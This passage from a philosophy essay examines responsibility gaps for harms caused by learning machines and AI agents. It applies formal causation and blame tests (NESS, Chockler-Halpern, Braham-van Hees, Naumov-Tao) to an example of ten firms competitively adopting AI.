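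Matthias's medical example is a program that learned to recognise lung cancer cells in microscope images. It is meant for places without an experienced pathologist, such as remote rural areas. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, and accepted more false alarms in return. A false alarm can cause a healthy patient great expense and distress. He thinks the programmer is not responsible for this harm, because she chose the less dangerous kind of error and the program's limits were known beforehand. Having a human expert check each result would defeat the program's purpose.

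The programmer in this example knew that false alarms would be the more common error. The example does not depend on anyone being surprised, or on the program learning while doctors use it. If the programmer is not to blame, it is because her choice was reasonable, not because she lacked control over it. A patient could fairly ask her why she chose that balance between errors, and she could explain.

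Recent writers have applied Matthias's argument to AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that a responsibility gap arises because users, developers and deployers all lack complete control over what an agent does. But drivers also lack complete control over their cars, and we still hold them responsible. Matthias's argument requires that people have too little control to be held responsible, which is harder to show. A developer who can test an agent, restrict its access and withdraw it from use still has a good deal of control over it.

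### Could we do without such machines?

Matthias says that society must either give up learning machines or live with the gap, and he dismisses giving them up as unrealistic. He argues that tasks such as traffic control and medical diagnosis are too complicated for simple programs that people can check, and that most citizens would not accept leaving these tasks undone.

He never mentions rivals, so he does not openly assume that competition forces anyone to adopt. His reason is a good one for the rural clinic, where the alternative to the classifier may be no diagnosis at all. It is much weaker for the lift, because a simple lift would still take the executive to his meeting, although people might wait a little longer on average. If the building's owner feels unable to do without an adaptive lift, this may well be because tenants would move to a building that has one.

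Matthias also says that human supervision of a machine can be impossible "for economic reasons". How much supervision a business can afford often depends on what its competitors spend. Suppose a rival offers cheaper tests, so a city hospital dismisses the pathologists who check the classifier's results. Patients then suffer from mistakes that the pathologists used to catch. Matthias's point that no expert is available does not excuse the hospital's managers, who had experts and dismissed them. In cases like this, the claim that we cannot do without the machine, or cannot supervise it, does assume pressure to adopt.

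Even if society could not do without learning machines, a particular owner might not have to install one. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) argues that people keep control because they have this kind of choice. It discusses the philosopher Robert Sparrow's example of a commander who activates an autonomous weapon, which then kills the wrong person. On this view, the commander had the control that blame requires because he could have left the weapon switched off.

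A defender of Matthias could point out that the commander controlled only whether to take a risk, not who would die. But we often blame people for taking risks. If the weapon was likely to kill the wrong people, the commander should not have used it. If it was safer than any alternative, he may have done nothing wrong, but only because his decision was right. Either way, we have to judge his decision to use the weapon, which Matthias's argument largely leaves out.

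### Four gaps instead of one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that Matthias described only one of several responsibility gaps. They also think these gaps can arise without machine learning, from complicated organisations, secretive companies or poor training.

The gap that Matthias described is the culpability gap, in which nobody deserves blame for a harm. In an example from Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, a car with an automated driving system has an avoidable crash. The driver relied on the system, the carmaker bought software from another company, and that company used machine learning from a third. Other drivers supplied data, and public agencies set the standards. Each may have a good excuse, because none could reasonably have predicted how the parts would work together. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that people who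 can count on having an excuse will take less care.

In a moral accountability gap, people cannot explain their own decisions to one another. A doctor who relies on an AI system for a diagnosis may be unable to tell her patient the reasons for it, even if she has done nothing wrong and the diagnosis is correct.

A public accountability gap arises when citizens cannot get an explanation from the public bodies that make decisions about them. Several US states hired private contractors to build the systems that allocate welfare benefits. Some contractors could not or would not explain the systems' mistakes, according to Virginia Eubanks's *Automating Inequality*, which Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite.

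The active responsibility gap concerns duties to prevent harm. People who design or use AI may not realise that they have such duties, or may lack the ability or motivation to fulfil them. For example, a manager at a technology company may believe that protecting her customers' privacy is not her job. A soldier may know the laws of war but use a new weapon illegally because he had too little training or could not resist pressure from his superiors.

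Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, objects that treating these as parts of one problem is confusing, because a remedy for one may do nothing for another. If a state made its benefits system easier to understand, claimants would get their explanations, but there might still be nobody to blame for a mistake.

The facts that open an active responsibility gap can also help close a culpability gap. If the technology manager did not know that privacy was her job but ought to have known, she is at fault for neglecting it. This matters for competitive adoption, where firms may understand their own machines perfectly well but regard the effects on everyone else as not their responsibility.

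### Blameless harm, indirect blame and control gaps

Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, deny that there are any responsibility gaps. They think that some harms are nobody's fault, so no blame is missing, and that for other harms, someone who designed, built or regulated the machine is indirectly to blame. They therefore reject Matthias's assumption that people are responsible only if they can control the machine's behaviour at the time.

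This assumption is doubtful. A drunk driver may have been unable to avoid a crash by the time it happened, but he could have decided not to drive. *Artificial agents* (Veluwenkamp and Hindriks, 2024) applies the same reasoning to machines. A fully self-driving car has no human operator, but it has "enablers", such as engineers and regulators, who make it possible for the car to drive itself. If the engineers were negligent, we can blame them for an accident even though they were nowhere near it.

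Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also argue that the idea of a responsibility gap contradicts itself. They define a gap as a case in which an artificial agent did something that calls for blame, but there is no human we can blame for it. If blame is called for, they say, we have a reason to blame someone. But we cannot have a reason to do something impossible, so there must be someone we can blame.

This argument is weaker than it looks. Matthias says only that nobody has enough control over the lift's behaviour to be responsible for it, not that the behaviour calls for blame. Reasons may also sometimes require the impossible, since a bankrupt person seems to have a reason to repay his friends even when he has no money. The point about earlier decisions is much harder to answer, because the people who build a learning machine nearly always had a chance to make it safer or not to release it.

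Many people still feel that somebody must be to blame, and Veluwenkamp and Hindriks suspect this is because people compare the machine with an adult human. Sparrow, for instance, points out that a person who did what an autonomous weapon did might face a charge of war crimes. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think a young child would be a better comparison, because young children are not yet capable of the moral judgement that blame requires.

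In their view, the real problem is a control gap. A machine has one if it has less control over its actions than the moral control it ought to have or at least imitate. Moral control is the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. A car cannot do this, but its designers can make it behave as if it could, for example by making it slow down when children are near the road. In practice, a machine has a control gap if it exposes people to more risk than is morally acceptable for a machine of its kind, even if years pass before anyone gets hurt.

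The people who make and regulate the machine have a duty to close this gap. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks describe four ways to do it:

- give the machine a capacity for moral judgement, if this is possible;
- make sure that human operators understand the machine and can step in when necessary;
- add safety barriers that prevent accidents or limit the damage;
- restrict where and how people may use the machine, as when regulators keep drones away from built-up areas.

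On this account, the executive's long wait may just be bad luck. The lift has a control gap only if it strands people more often, or for longer, than anyone should have to accept. The cancer classifier has such a gap only if it gives too many false alarms or misses too many cancers.

A defender of Matthias could say that this understates the difference between learning machines and ordinary accidents. The technician who lost the Mars vehicle had bad luck, but the lift's manufacturer deliberately sells a machine that has to make mistakes to learn. If such machines take over more work, society may have to accept a steady stream of harms that their makers expected but for which nobody is to blame.

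Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller think that we already accept something similar with bridges, which occasionally collapse even though their builders took every reasonable precaution. As Santoni de Sio and Mecacci report their view, such failures are morally acceptable as long as the technology reduces risk overall, nobody bears more risk than necessary, and engineers make failures as rare as they can. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that we know what reasonable care means for a bridge, while people are still arguing about what it means for AI.

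That reply only partly helps Matthias. If there is no agreed standard for testing lifts, we may not know whether a manufacturer was careless. But this uncertainty should shrink as standards develop, whereas Matthias thought the responsibility gap would widen as learning machines spread.

### Kiener's lorry driver

Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that when AI causes harm, the problem is that too many people are responsible. By "responsible" he means answerable rather than blameworthy, and he thinks people can be answerable for harms they could not have predicted or controlled.

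He borrows an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver does not deserve blame. But if he told the child's parents that it was just bad luck and had nothing to do with him, they would be right to be appalled. He owes them an answer, even if he can say little more than that he did his best and could not stop in time.

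Kiener proposes that people are answerable for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm. The lorry driver meets both conditions, because he hit the child and all drivers have an obligation to avoid hitting people. He is answerable even though he took all the care anyone could expect.

Other philosophers disagree. David Shoemaker holds that people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement, and the accident did not reflect the driver's. In response, Kiener draws on John Gardner's idea that a reason does not disappear when we fail to act on it. If you had good reason to take your children to the beach today and could not, you should take them tomorrow, or at least apologise. Likewise, the driver's reason to protect pedestrians remained after he hit the child. It now requires him to do the next best thing, which includes answering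 to the parents.

Many people can meet Kiener's condition at once. In one of his examples, Carol designs software that makes a self-driving car speed up when the road looks clear, but the software sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, who owns the car, has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip badly in the wet. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash. Carol and Dan both contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against crashes, so both are answerable. Kiener does not think that one person's answerability reduces the other's.

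Testers, interface designers, safety consultants, executives and regulators also contribute to a real car. Kiener therefore argues that we cannot realistically demand answers from everyone involved, but that it would be arbitrary and unfair to pick out a few of them. He suggests that it would help if some people volunteered to take responsibility, because others could then fairly hold them to account.

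Matthias's defenders could object that even if people answer for the harm, there is still nobody to blame. Kiener replies that if people answered properly for the harm they do, it is unclear why we would still need to blame them, unless their answers showed they were at fault. This may be too optimistic, since victims might also want compensation or want somebody penalized. But Matthias himself counts being able to explain one's intentions and beliefs as one meaning of responsibility. In that sense, Kiener's lorry driver is a good counterexample to the claim that responsibility always requires control.

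Kiener's condition is harder to apply to the ten firms. Drivers clearly have an obligation not to run people over, but it is debatable whether a firm has an obligation to protect its whole industry from the effects of too much AI. If it has no such obligation, it fails the second part of the condition, although it could still be answerable for some other reason.

The threshold version also raises a problem about causes. Kiener discusses harms for which each person's action was enough by itself, and harms for which every person's action was necessary. If exactly six firms adopt AI, the second description fits, because all six adoptions are necessary. If all ten adopt, neither description fits, because no single adoption is enough or necessary.

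### Replacing or redefining the gap

Some philosophers think the concept of a responsibility gap is itself flawed. Veluwenkamp (2025), in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, proposes replacing it with two other concepts. An epistemic responsibility gap is a difficulty in finding out who is to blame. A control misalignment occurs when control is not distributed as it should be. For example, a safety driver might have the job of taking over from a self-driving car but get too little warning to do so.

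Veluwenkamp denies that one concept can serve both purposes. The proposal has practical advantages, because an investigation might solve the first problem, while the second calls for a better design. But an epistemic gap exists only if somebody is to blame, and Matthias's point was that sometimes nobody is. Matthias's defenders will feel that Veluwenkamp has changed the subject. Whether that is a fault depends on whether the kind of case Matthias describes exists, which Veluwenkamp doubts.

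Da Silva keeps the concept but defines a responsibility gap as a case where the leading theories of responsibility assign less responsibility for something than our robust intuitions demand. This explains why natural disasters do not create gaps. If a storm destroys your house despite every reasonable precaution, you may wish someone were responsible, but it would be unreasonable to insist that someone is.

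A gap can also exist when some people are partly responsible. In 1987 a ferry sank in the English Channel and nearly two hundred people drowned. According to Philip Pettit, whom Da Silva quotes, the official inquiry found the ferry company extremely sloppy, but the courts found no individual seriously enough at fault to justify a penalty that seemed to match the disaster. This resembles the harm that Thompson thought was left over after we blame everyone who deserves it. Da Silva nevertheless distinguishes responsibility gaps from the problem of many hands, partly because a committee of only three people can produce a gap.

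On Da Silva's definition, Matthias needs another premise. Even if nobody had enough control over the lift to be responsible for the executive's wait, there is a gap only if we have a strong and settled sense that somebody ought to be responsible. Many people will not feel this about a missed meeting, but they are more likely to feel it about a healthy patient who was told she had cancer.

It is also unclear where people intuitively place responsibility. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) cites Noh's finding that ordinary people spread responsibility across networks of humans and AI systems. If they assign some of it to the machine, they may expect less from its maker. When theory and intuition conflict, either could be mistaken. John Danaher thinks some responsibility gaps are desirable, because a machine could make tragic choices and spare people the anguish of making them.

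Still, Matthias's defenders have good reason to adopt this definition. It fits his complaint that the usual ways of assigning responsibility conflict with our sense of justice. It also avoids the charge of self-contradiction, since a theory can disagree with our intuitions without contradicting itself. But they would have to give up the idea that facts about machines alone can establish a gap.

### When every machine works as intended

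Matthias's gap arises because a machine does something its maker and operator could not predict, but competitive adoption can do harm even if every machine works as intended. In the additive version of the ten-firm example, each firm ends at −7 because all ten adopted AI, not because any system made a mistake. The two problems can therefore occur separately or together.

| | Few contributors | Many contributors |
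|---|---|---|
| **Predictable machine** | An ordinary lift breaks down because its owner ignored the maintenance schedule. | Ten firms replace staff with AI systems that work well, and too few customers can then afford what the firms sell. |
| **Unpredictable machine** | An adaptive lift strands an executive for half an hour. | A self-driving car crashes after several companies, a driver and public agencies each contributed to how it behaved. |

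Responsibility is easy to assign for the ordinary lift, because the owner did not follow the manual. The adaptive lift is the case Matthias had in mind. The self-driving car combines his problem with Thompson's, since we may be unable to predict what the car will do and have trouble saying who contributed what. This combination could become more common. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns that companies could release large numbers of autonomous AI agents into the economy, and that some might keep operating after their owners had died or hidden behind anonymous shell companies.

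The ten firms have a problem of many hands without Matthias's gap. His own rule even counts against the firms, because it makes operators responsible for the consequences of machines that work as specified. But a manual for customer service software explains how the software will handle enquiries, not what will happen to people's spending if nine other firms buy similar software. A firm that follows the manual controls its own machine but not what its rivals do.

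There need not be a control gap either. If each of the ten systems were as safe as anyone could reasonably ask, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would have no complaint about the machines. Their suggestion that regulators restrict how people use machines could still help, but only if regulators considered all ten adoptions together. Better engineering would not help, because the loss in the example does not come from errors. It could even increase the loss, since each firm would have a stronger reason to adopt a more reliable system.

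## Formal tests for who is responsible when many contribute

The AI systems in the ten-firm example all work as intended, so any responsibility for the loss must come from the firms' choices. Lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists have proposed exact tests for whether one party is responsible for an outcome that many produced. In the threshold version of the example, every firm loses 7 once six or more adopt. If all ten adopt, every firm is responsible under some tests and none is under others.

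### Which adoptions caused the loss?

The but-for test is the usual test for causation. It counts an action as a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. When all ten firms adopt, no firm's adoption passes this test, because the other nine would have caused the loss anyway.

Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* illustrates the same difficulty with an election. If a candidate wins 6–5, each of the six votes is a but-for cause of the victory, but if the candidate wins 11–0, none is, because changing one vote would not change the result. The but-for test therefore has the strange implication that extra votes for the winner can leave the victory without a cause.

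The NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test avoids this result. The idea goes back to H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré's work on causation in law. Under the test, an action is a cause if it belongs to a set of actual conditions that was enough to produce the outcome but would not have been enough without that action. *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (Braham and van Hees, 2009) gives the example of three walkers who lift a tree trunk off an injured jogger, although two could have managed it. Each walker belongs to a pair that was enough to lift the trunk, and no walker could have lifted it alone, so all three helped to cause the rescue.

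In the threshold version, the loss occurs if at least six of the ten firms adopt. Ten firms can form 210 groups of six, and each firm belongs to 126 of them. A firm needs to belong to only one such group to be a cause, so all ten are causes. Thompson's looser test, which ignores the surplus contributors, gives the same answer.

*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) offers a compromise. In a simple case like this one, we may change only the actions we are testing and must leave everyone else's as they were. No single adoption is then a cause, because no firm could have prevented the loss alone. Any five adoptions together are a cause, because if those five firms had refused, only five would have adopted and the loss would not have occurred. Each firm is therefore part of a cause without being a cause by itself, which seems a fair description of the firms' position.

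The order of events can matter too. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's hits first. Billy's would have broken the bottle if hers had missed, but Chockler and Halpern count only Suzy's throw as a cause. The ten firms choose at the same time, but real firms adopt one after another. If the staff and suppliers needed to reverse adoption disappear as soon as the sixth firm adopts, the last four firms are in Billy's position, and only the first six caused the loss.

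### Degrees of responsibility

Treating a voter in an 11–0 landslide like a voter in a 6–5 victory may seem wrong, so Chockler and Halpern define a degree of responsibility. It is 0 for anything that is not a cause and 1/(*k* + 1) for anything that is, where *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change to make the cause decisive. In the 11–0 vote, five other people would have to switch sides before one vote could decide the result, so each voter has a degree of 1/6.

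When all ten firms adopt, four others would have to refuse before any one firm became decisive. So *k* is 4, and each firm's degree of responsibility for the loss is 1/5.

| Firms adopting | Others who would have to refuse | Degree for each adopter | Sum over adopters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| 7 | 1 | 1/2 | 3.5 |
| 8 | 2 | 1/3 | 2.67 |
| 9 | 3 | 1/4 | 2.25 |
| 10 | 4 | 1/5 | 2 |

The sums show that these degrees are not shares of the loss. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) describes them as measures of how critical each cause was. They are useful for judging how close a firm came to being able to prevent the loss, but they are a poor measure of blame, because the six adopters could each halve their degree of responsibility by persuading a seventh firm to join them.

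We hardly need such a measure in the additive version. Each adoption adds 10 to the loss, for a total of 100, so the but-for test identifies each firm's contribution exactly.

The degree of responsibility depends on how we describe the outcome. Each firm's degree is 1 for the total reaching 100, since any refusal would have prevented that, but only 1/5 for the total reaching at least 60, because six adoptions would have been enough. Thompson's advice to specify precisely what we hold people responsible for therefore applies to formal measures too.

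Chockler and Halpern also define a degree of blame, which is roughly the degree of responsibility a person should have expected to bear, given their beliefs before they acted. Suppose ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner, and only one has live bullets, but none of them knows which one. The marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

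For the ten firms, this measure has the awkward result that a firm is less to blame for adopting when the loss is certain than when it is uncertain. If a firm is certain that its nine rivals will adopt, its degree of blame for adopting is 1/5. If it thinks each rival is as likely to refuse as to adopt, its degree of blame is about 0.36, even though the loss then has only an even chance of happening. The blame is higher because exactly six firms adopt in nearly half of the losses it should expect, which makes its own adoption decisive.

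Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave people's intentions and the alternatives open to them out of their definitions, which they do not present as a full account of moral responsibility. For instance, whether President Truman was wrong to drop atom bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki depends partly on what else he could have done.

### Braham and van Hees on avoiding a contribution

In a 2009 paper, the philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees propose that a person is responsible for an outcome if the person chose autonomously, the choice was a cause of the outcome under the NESS test, and the person had a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise. They apply this test to individual people, but a company whose board can weigh its options plausibly meets the autonomy condition too.

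The most distinctive part of their account is how they understand doing otherwise. A person could have done otherwise if another reasonable option had a higher "avoidance potential", meaning a better chance of not being one of the causes of the outcome, even if the person could not have prevented it. Suppose two snipers shoot the same victim at the same moment, and each would have fired whatever the other did. Neither could have saved the victim, but each could have avoided being a cause of the death by not firing, so both are responsible.

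The same reasoning applies to the ten firms. A firm that refuses is never a cause of the loss. A firm that adopts is a cause whenever five or more rivals also adopt. So if a firm thought five or more rivals might adopt, refusing had the higher avoidance potential. As long as refusing was also a reasonable option, all ten firms are responsible for the loss.

Braham and van Hees reach the same conclusion about herders who ruin a shared pasture. Each herder does best by keeping a full herd, but could reasonably have kept fewer animals and so avoided contributing to the damage. If every herder's animals contributed, every herder is responsible. Braham and van Hees think Thompson and Pettit were too quick to conclude that individual responsibility falls short, because they had not formally analysed what each person could have done.

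In Pettit's example of the safety device that all three employees opposed, Braham and van Hees point out that each employee could have avoided contributing to the decision by voting no on every question. If it is acceptable to vote against one's real opinion, all three are responsible. If it is not, perhaps because the employees have a duty to give their honest judgement, Pettit is right that nobody is responsible. Braham and van Hees call an outcome for which no individual is responsible a responsibility void.

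A void can also arise from a reasonable mistake. If each of the ten firms had good reason to be sure that at most four rivals would adopt, adopting would have seemed as safe as refusing. All ten could then cause the loss without any being responsible. Braham and van Hees (2018), in *Voids or Fragmentation*, think such cases are unusual in committees but admit that their reasons are not very convincing elsewhere. In a market, several firms could easily each believe they were among the first to adopt, though this belief becomes harder to justify once their rivals start announcing their plans.

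Other voids come from failures to coordinate. Two friends agree to meet but forget to say where, and one goes to Grand Central Station while the other goes to Café Central. If both places seemed equally likely, neither friend could have improved the chance of meeting, so neither is responsible for missing the other. Braham and van Hees mention a more harmful case, an account of Indian sharecropping in which a failure to coordinate helps to keep people poor.

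A similar void can occur in the threshold version. The firms do best as a group if exactly five of them adopt. If each firm thinks every rival is equally likely to adopt or refuse, adopting and refusing leave it equally likely to contribute to missing this outcome. Nobody is then responsible for the industry missing its best result, although every adopter is still responsible for the loss. Whether there is a void therefore depends on which feature of the outcome we ask about.

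### The dictatorship theorem

People can also be responsible for different features of the same outcome, which Braham and van Hees call fragmentation. In their example, a committee has to hire Ben, Alice or Charlie. Ben and Alice are social choice theorists, while Charlie is an econometrician. The vote is tied, and the chair breaks the tie in favour of Ben. A member who voted for Alice is partly responsible for the hiring of a theorist, but not of a man. A member who voted for Charlie is partly responsible for the hiring of a man, but not of a theorist. Only the chair is responsible for every feature of the result.

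They prove that any way of making decisions that rules out both voids and fragmentation must be a dictatorship, meaning here that someone can bring about any of the possible outcomes, whatever everyone else does.

The proof starts by assuming that there are no voids and no fragmentation. Somebody is then responsible for each feature of the outcome, and everyone who is responsible for any feature is responsible for all of them. If the committee hires Ben, a person who did as much as possible to get Alice hired is not responsible for the fact that Alice lost, and so cannot be responsible for any feature of the result. Only people who did as much as possible for Ben can be responsible. The proof then shows that the smallest group that can force a given outcome must have only one member.

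The theorem requires at least three possible outcomes and allows any set of outcomes to count as a feature for which someone might be responsible. It assumes that each person has beliefs about how likely the others are to make each choice, and that every option open to a person counts as reasonable. It also makes the technical assumption that the option giving someone the highest chance of contributing to a feature also gives them the lowest chance of contributing to its absence. Braham and van Hees concede that it may be difficult to establish exactly when this last assumption holds.

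The theorem can apply to a market, which has no voting rule, because it needs only a fixed relation between what people choose and what happens. Braham and van Hees explicitly include decentralised choices. If we distinguish only between loss and no loss, the ten firms have two possible outcomes and the theorem does not apply. If we also distinguish outcomes by which firms adopted, there are 1,024, and responsibility is fragmented because each firm is responsible only for its own adoption.

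Fragmentation of this kind is hardly a problem, and Braham and van Hees agree that it can be desirable when people act separately. They worry about it mainly within institutions, where people with the same role and influence might expect to bear the same responsibility. The theorem also shows only that a void or fragmentation must arise for some combination of choices, which people may not actually make. So it gives us no reason to think that competing firms escape responsibility for the harm they do together. In a market, we should instead expect different firms to be responsible for different things.

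### Could anyone have guaranteed a better outcome?

Several papers from 2025 use a much stricter test. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, hold someone responsible for an outcome only if, at some point, that person could have prevented it no matter what anyone else did. They call an outcome for which no one is responsible a responsibility gap. This is a void in Braham and van Hees's sense, and it can occur without any learning machine.

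One of their examples is the procedure for launching American nuclear missiles. The president has to authorise the launch, and two officers must then turn their keys at the same time. If the missiles are launched, all three are responsible, because each could have stopped the launch. But if the country is under attack and the president decides not to retaliate, nobody is responsible for the lack of a response. The president could not have guaranteed a launch, since either officer might have refused to turn a key.

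By this standard, none of the ten firms is ever responsible for the loss, even if exactly six adopt. Each firm chose without knowing what its rivals would do, and refusing would not have guaranteed safety, because six or more of the others might have adopted.

| Test | All ten adopt | Exactly six adopt |
|---|---|---|
| But-for | No firm is a cause | All six adopters are causes |
| NESS | All ten are causes | All six adopters are causes |
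| Degree of responsibility | 1/5 each | 1 for each adopter |
| Braham and van Hees | All ten are responsible, if refusing was reasonable | All six adopters are responsible, if refusing was reasonable |
| Naumov and Tao | Nobody is responsible | Nobody is responsible |

Naumov and Tao prove that, for yes-or-no decisions in which everyone knows what has happened so far, only an "elected dictatorship" has no responsibility voids. In an elected dictatorship, however the decision unfolds, at some point one person can guarantee either answer. For instance, a dean may decide a question or pass it to a committee. Each committee member can be outvoted, but the dean had full control at the start, so the dean is responsible for whatever the committee decides. The result fails if there are three possible answers, because one person may then be able to block each of them without being able to guarantee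 any.

When people lack information, Naumov and Tao hold them responsible only if they also knew which action would have worked. Someone who draws the short straw could have picked the other one, but could not have known that it was longer. This requirement weakens the link between dictators and voids, because a decision procedure can be free of voids even if it can unfold without anyone ever knowing how to guarantee whichever answer they want.

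A market has no elected dictator, so this test will often leave nobody responsible for what rivals do together. But we should be careful about drawing moral conclusions from that result. In *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) describe how Naumov's uncle braked for a yellow light and was hit from behind by a heavy lorry. In their model, the lorry could not have stopped in time, but the uncle could have avoided the crash by driving on. He is therefore the only person responsible, although he was trying to obey the law. The test identifies who could have prevented the crash at that moment, without considering whether the lorry driver should have been following so closely.

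Jiang and Naumov also study diffusion, the opposite of a void, in which more than one person is responsible and each may blame the others. If two factories release waste into a river and the fish die only because both did, each factory could have saved the fish, so both are responsible. Letting people act one after another can remove some voids, because those who act later know more about what their choices will do, but it cannot remove diffusion that already exists when everyone acts at once.

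Taking turns does not always remove a responsibility void either. In many US states, a prisoner on death row receives clemency only if both a board and the governor support it. If both refuse, neither could have guaranteed the prisoner's survival, whoever decided first. We would still expect each to explain their refusal, especially if the prisoner turned out to be innocent.

Checking a complicated procedure for voids or diffusion is also hard. Jiang and Naumov study procedures in which each person acts once, in a fixed order, and a logical formula describes which results are unacceptable. They show that checking for voids is complete for the complexity class Π₃, and checking for diffusion is complete for Π₂. Most computer scientists believe that no efficient method can solve such problems in every case. This difficulty matters little for ten identical firms but could matter for a large network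 of people and AI agents.

### Responsibility for leaving nobody responsible

Even if nobody could have prevented a harm, somebody may have been able to ensure that someone would be responsible for it. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) calls this second-order responsibility. For example, if a conference paper goes unreviewed because the chair failed to assign a reviewer, the chair is responsible for the fact that nobody was responsible for reviewing it.

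They illustrate this with two factories that decide in turn whether to release waste. Either factory's waste is enough to kill the fish. If both release it, neither could have saved the fish, because the first could not control the second, and by the time the second chose, the first's waste was already enough to kill them. But if the first factory had held back, the second would have had full control over whether the fish died and would have been responsible for any deaths. The first factory is therefore second-order responsible.

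Someone is third-order responsible if they could have ensured that someone would be responsible at the first or second order, and higher orders are defined the same way. Jiang and Naumov prove that when *n* people each act once in turn, and at least one combination of choices is acceptable, somebody is always responsible at order *n* or lower.

Suppose the ten firms in the threshold version choose in turn, each knowing what the earlier ones did, and all ten adopt. A firm can guarantee that there will be no loss only if at least four firms have already refused, so no firm was ever in that position. A firm that came after three refusals could have put a later firm in that position by refusing too, and a firm that came after two refusals could have put a later firm in the position of having three refusals before it. Working back to the point where nobody has refused, we find that each of the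 first six firms is fifth-order responsible. The sixth is the last because its refusal would have left exactly four firms to make the four further refusals needed, while only three firms came after the seventh.

This method singles out the early adopters, whom the other tests treat like everyone else when the firms choose at the same time. But fifth-order responsibility is a weak basis for blame. If the first firm had refused, it might not have saved anyone from the loss. Its refusal would have guaranteed only that, if the loss happened, someone would be responsible at a lower order. The method also leaves six firms responsible, so they could still blame one another.

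Jiang and Naumov contrast this approach with group responsibility, which assigns an outcome to the smallest groups that could have prevented it. When the ten firms choose at once, any five form such a group. There are 252 of these groups, and each firm belongs to 126. This correctly shows that the firms needed to cooperate, but not which five should have refused.

### Does the accountability horizon apply to rivals?

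*The Accountability Horizon* presents a theorem about groups of people and AI agents that influence one another. It sets out four requirements for dividing responsibility among them:

- Attributability: only those who had some individual effect on an outcome can bear responsibility for it.
- Foreseeability: nobody's share can be greater than the probability with which they could foresee the outcome.
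- Non-vacuity: at least one share must be larger than some minimum.
- Completeness: the shares must add up to exactly 1.

The theorem concerns feedback loops that include both people and AI agents, such as a doctor who corrects a diagnostic system that then influences the doctor's next decision. An AI agent's autonomy score is how far it acts outside what its human supervisor would approve, multiplied by how far its beliefs are independent of the supervisor's. If every AI agent in the loop scores at least *a*, there are some joint outcomes that nobody in the loop can foresee with a probability above 1 − *a*. In a loop with *c* members, the shares can therefore add up to at most *c*(1 − *a*). If *a* is greater than 1 − 1/*c*, this maximum is less than 1 and the requirements contradict one another.

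For example, in a loop of three with a score of 0.7, each member can bear at most 0.3 of the responsibility. The shares add up to at most 0.9, so at least a tenth of the responsibility belongs to nobody. The paper also tests the theorem on 3,000 randomly generated groups, but this only confirms that the calculations follow from the model.

If all ten firms are certain to adopt in the threshold version, no firm individually affects whether the loss happens. Attributability then requires every firm's share to be 0, while completeness requires the shares to add up to 1. These requirements conflict even without AI agents or feedback loops. The theorem excludes such cases by assuming that people can foresee an outcome only if they have some effect on it. The ten firms do not fit the model because each can foresee the loss perfectly but has no individual effect on it.

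The paper cites the NESS test to support attributability, but all ten firms would count as causes under that test. If we used it in place of the paper's measure of individual effect, we could give each firm a tenth of the responsibility and meet all four requirements, as long as the minimum share was at most a tenth.

The requirements themselves are also doubtful. Suppose someone loads one bullet into a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, fires at a stranger and kills him. The gunman could foresee only a one-in-six chance of the death, but nobody would say he bears only a sixth of the responsibility. Completeness assumes a fixed amount of responsibility to divide, which many philosophers deny. The theorem shows that these particular requirements can conflict when AI agents become hard to predict, but it is much less convincing as proof that nobody could fairly be held accountable.

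### Knowledge, fairness and the cost of refusing

Most of these tests start from an agreed description of what would have happened if people had chosen differently. The ten firms know that the threshold is six, but real companies don't know how much adoption their industry can bear. Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame can allow for this ignorance. If a board is sure that all its rivals will adopt, but thinks there is only a one in ten chance that any threshold exists, its degree of blame falls from 1/5 to 1/50. Chockler and Halpern recognise that what someone should have known may matter more than what they actually believed. To calculate blame on that basis, we would first have to decide what a careful board should have known.

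The tests also leave out much of the information needed to compare firms fairly. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) describes an election in which one voter controls 1,000 votes and may split them between the candidates, while another controls a single vote. If both support the winner, the second voter has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, because one change by the larger voter could make the single vote decisive. A tiny firm could likewise score 1/2 for a loss almost entirely due to a giant competitor. Its score would be the same whether it had led the rush to adopt AI or followed reluctantly after losing half its customers.

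Braham and van Hees's test depends most on what it was reasonable to ask of people. They do not hold a driver responsible for a bank robbery if he gave up his car because an armed robber threatened to kill him. Nor would they ask a herder to keep all his animals off the pasture if his family would starve. They call an option "eligible" if we can reasonably expect someone to take it, and whether it is eligible can depend on what others do. It might be reasonable to expect a firm to refuse if four of its nine rivals also refuse, but not if all nine adopt.

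They deliberately leave it to others to say which options are eligible. In the threshold version, a firm that refused to adopt while its nine rivals adopted would have ended at −7 instead of −4. If that is too much to ask of a firm, refusing was not an eligible option, so none of the ten firms is responsible and the loss is a responsibility void. Otherwise, all ten are responsible.

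## Whether competition excuses those who take part

Whether we can reasonably expect a firm to refuse to take part depends on which excuses we accept from people who act under competitive pressure. Four are common: "someone else would have done it", "we did not know", "we had no choice", and "it is unfair that only we should lose out by stopping".

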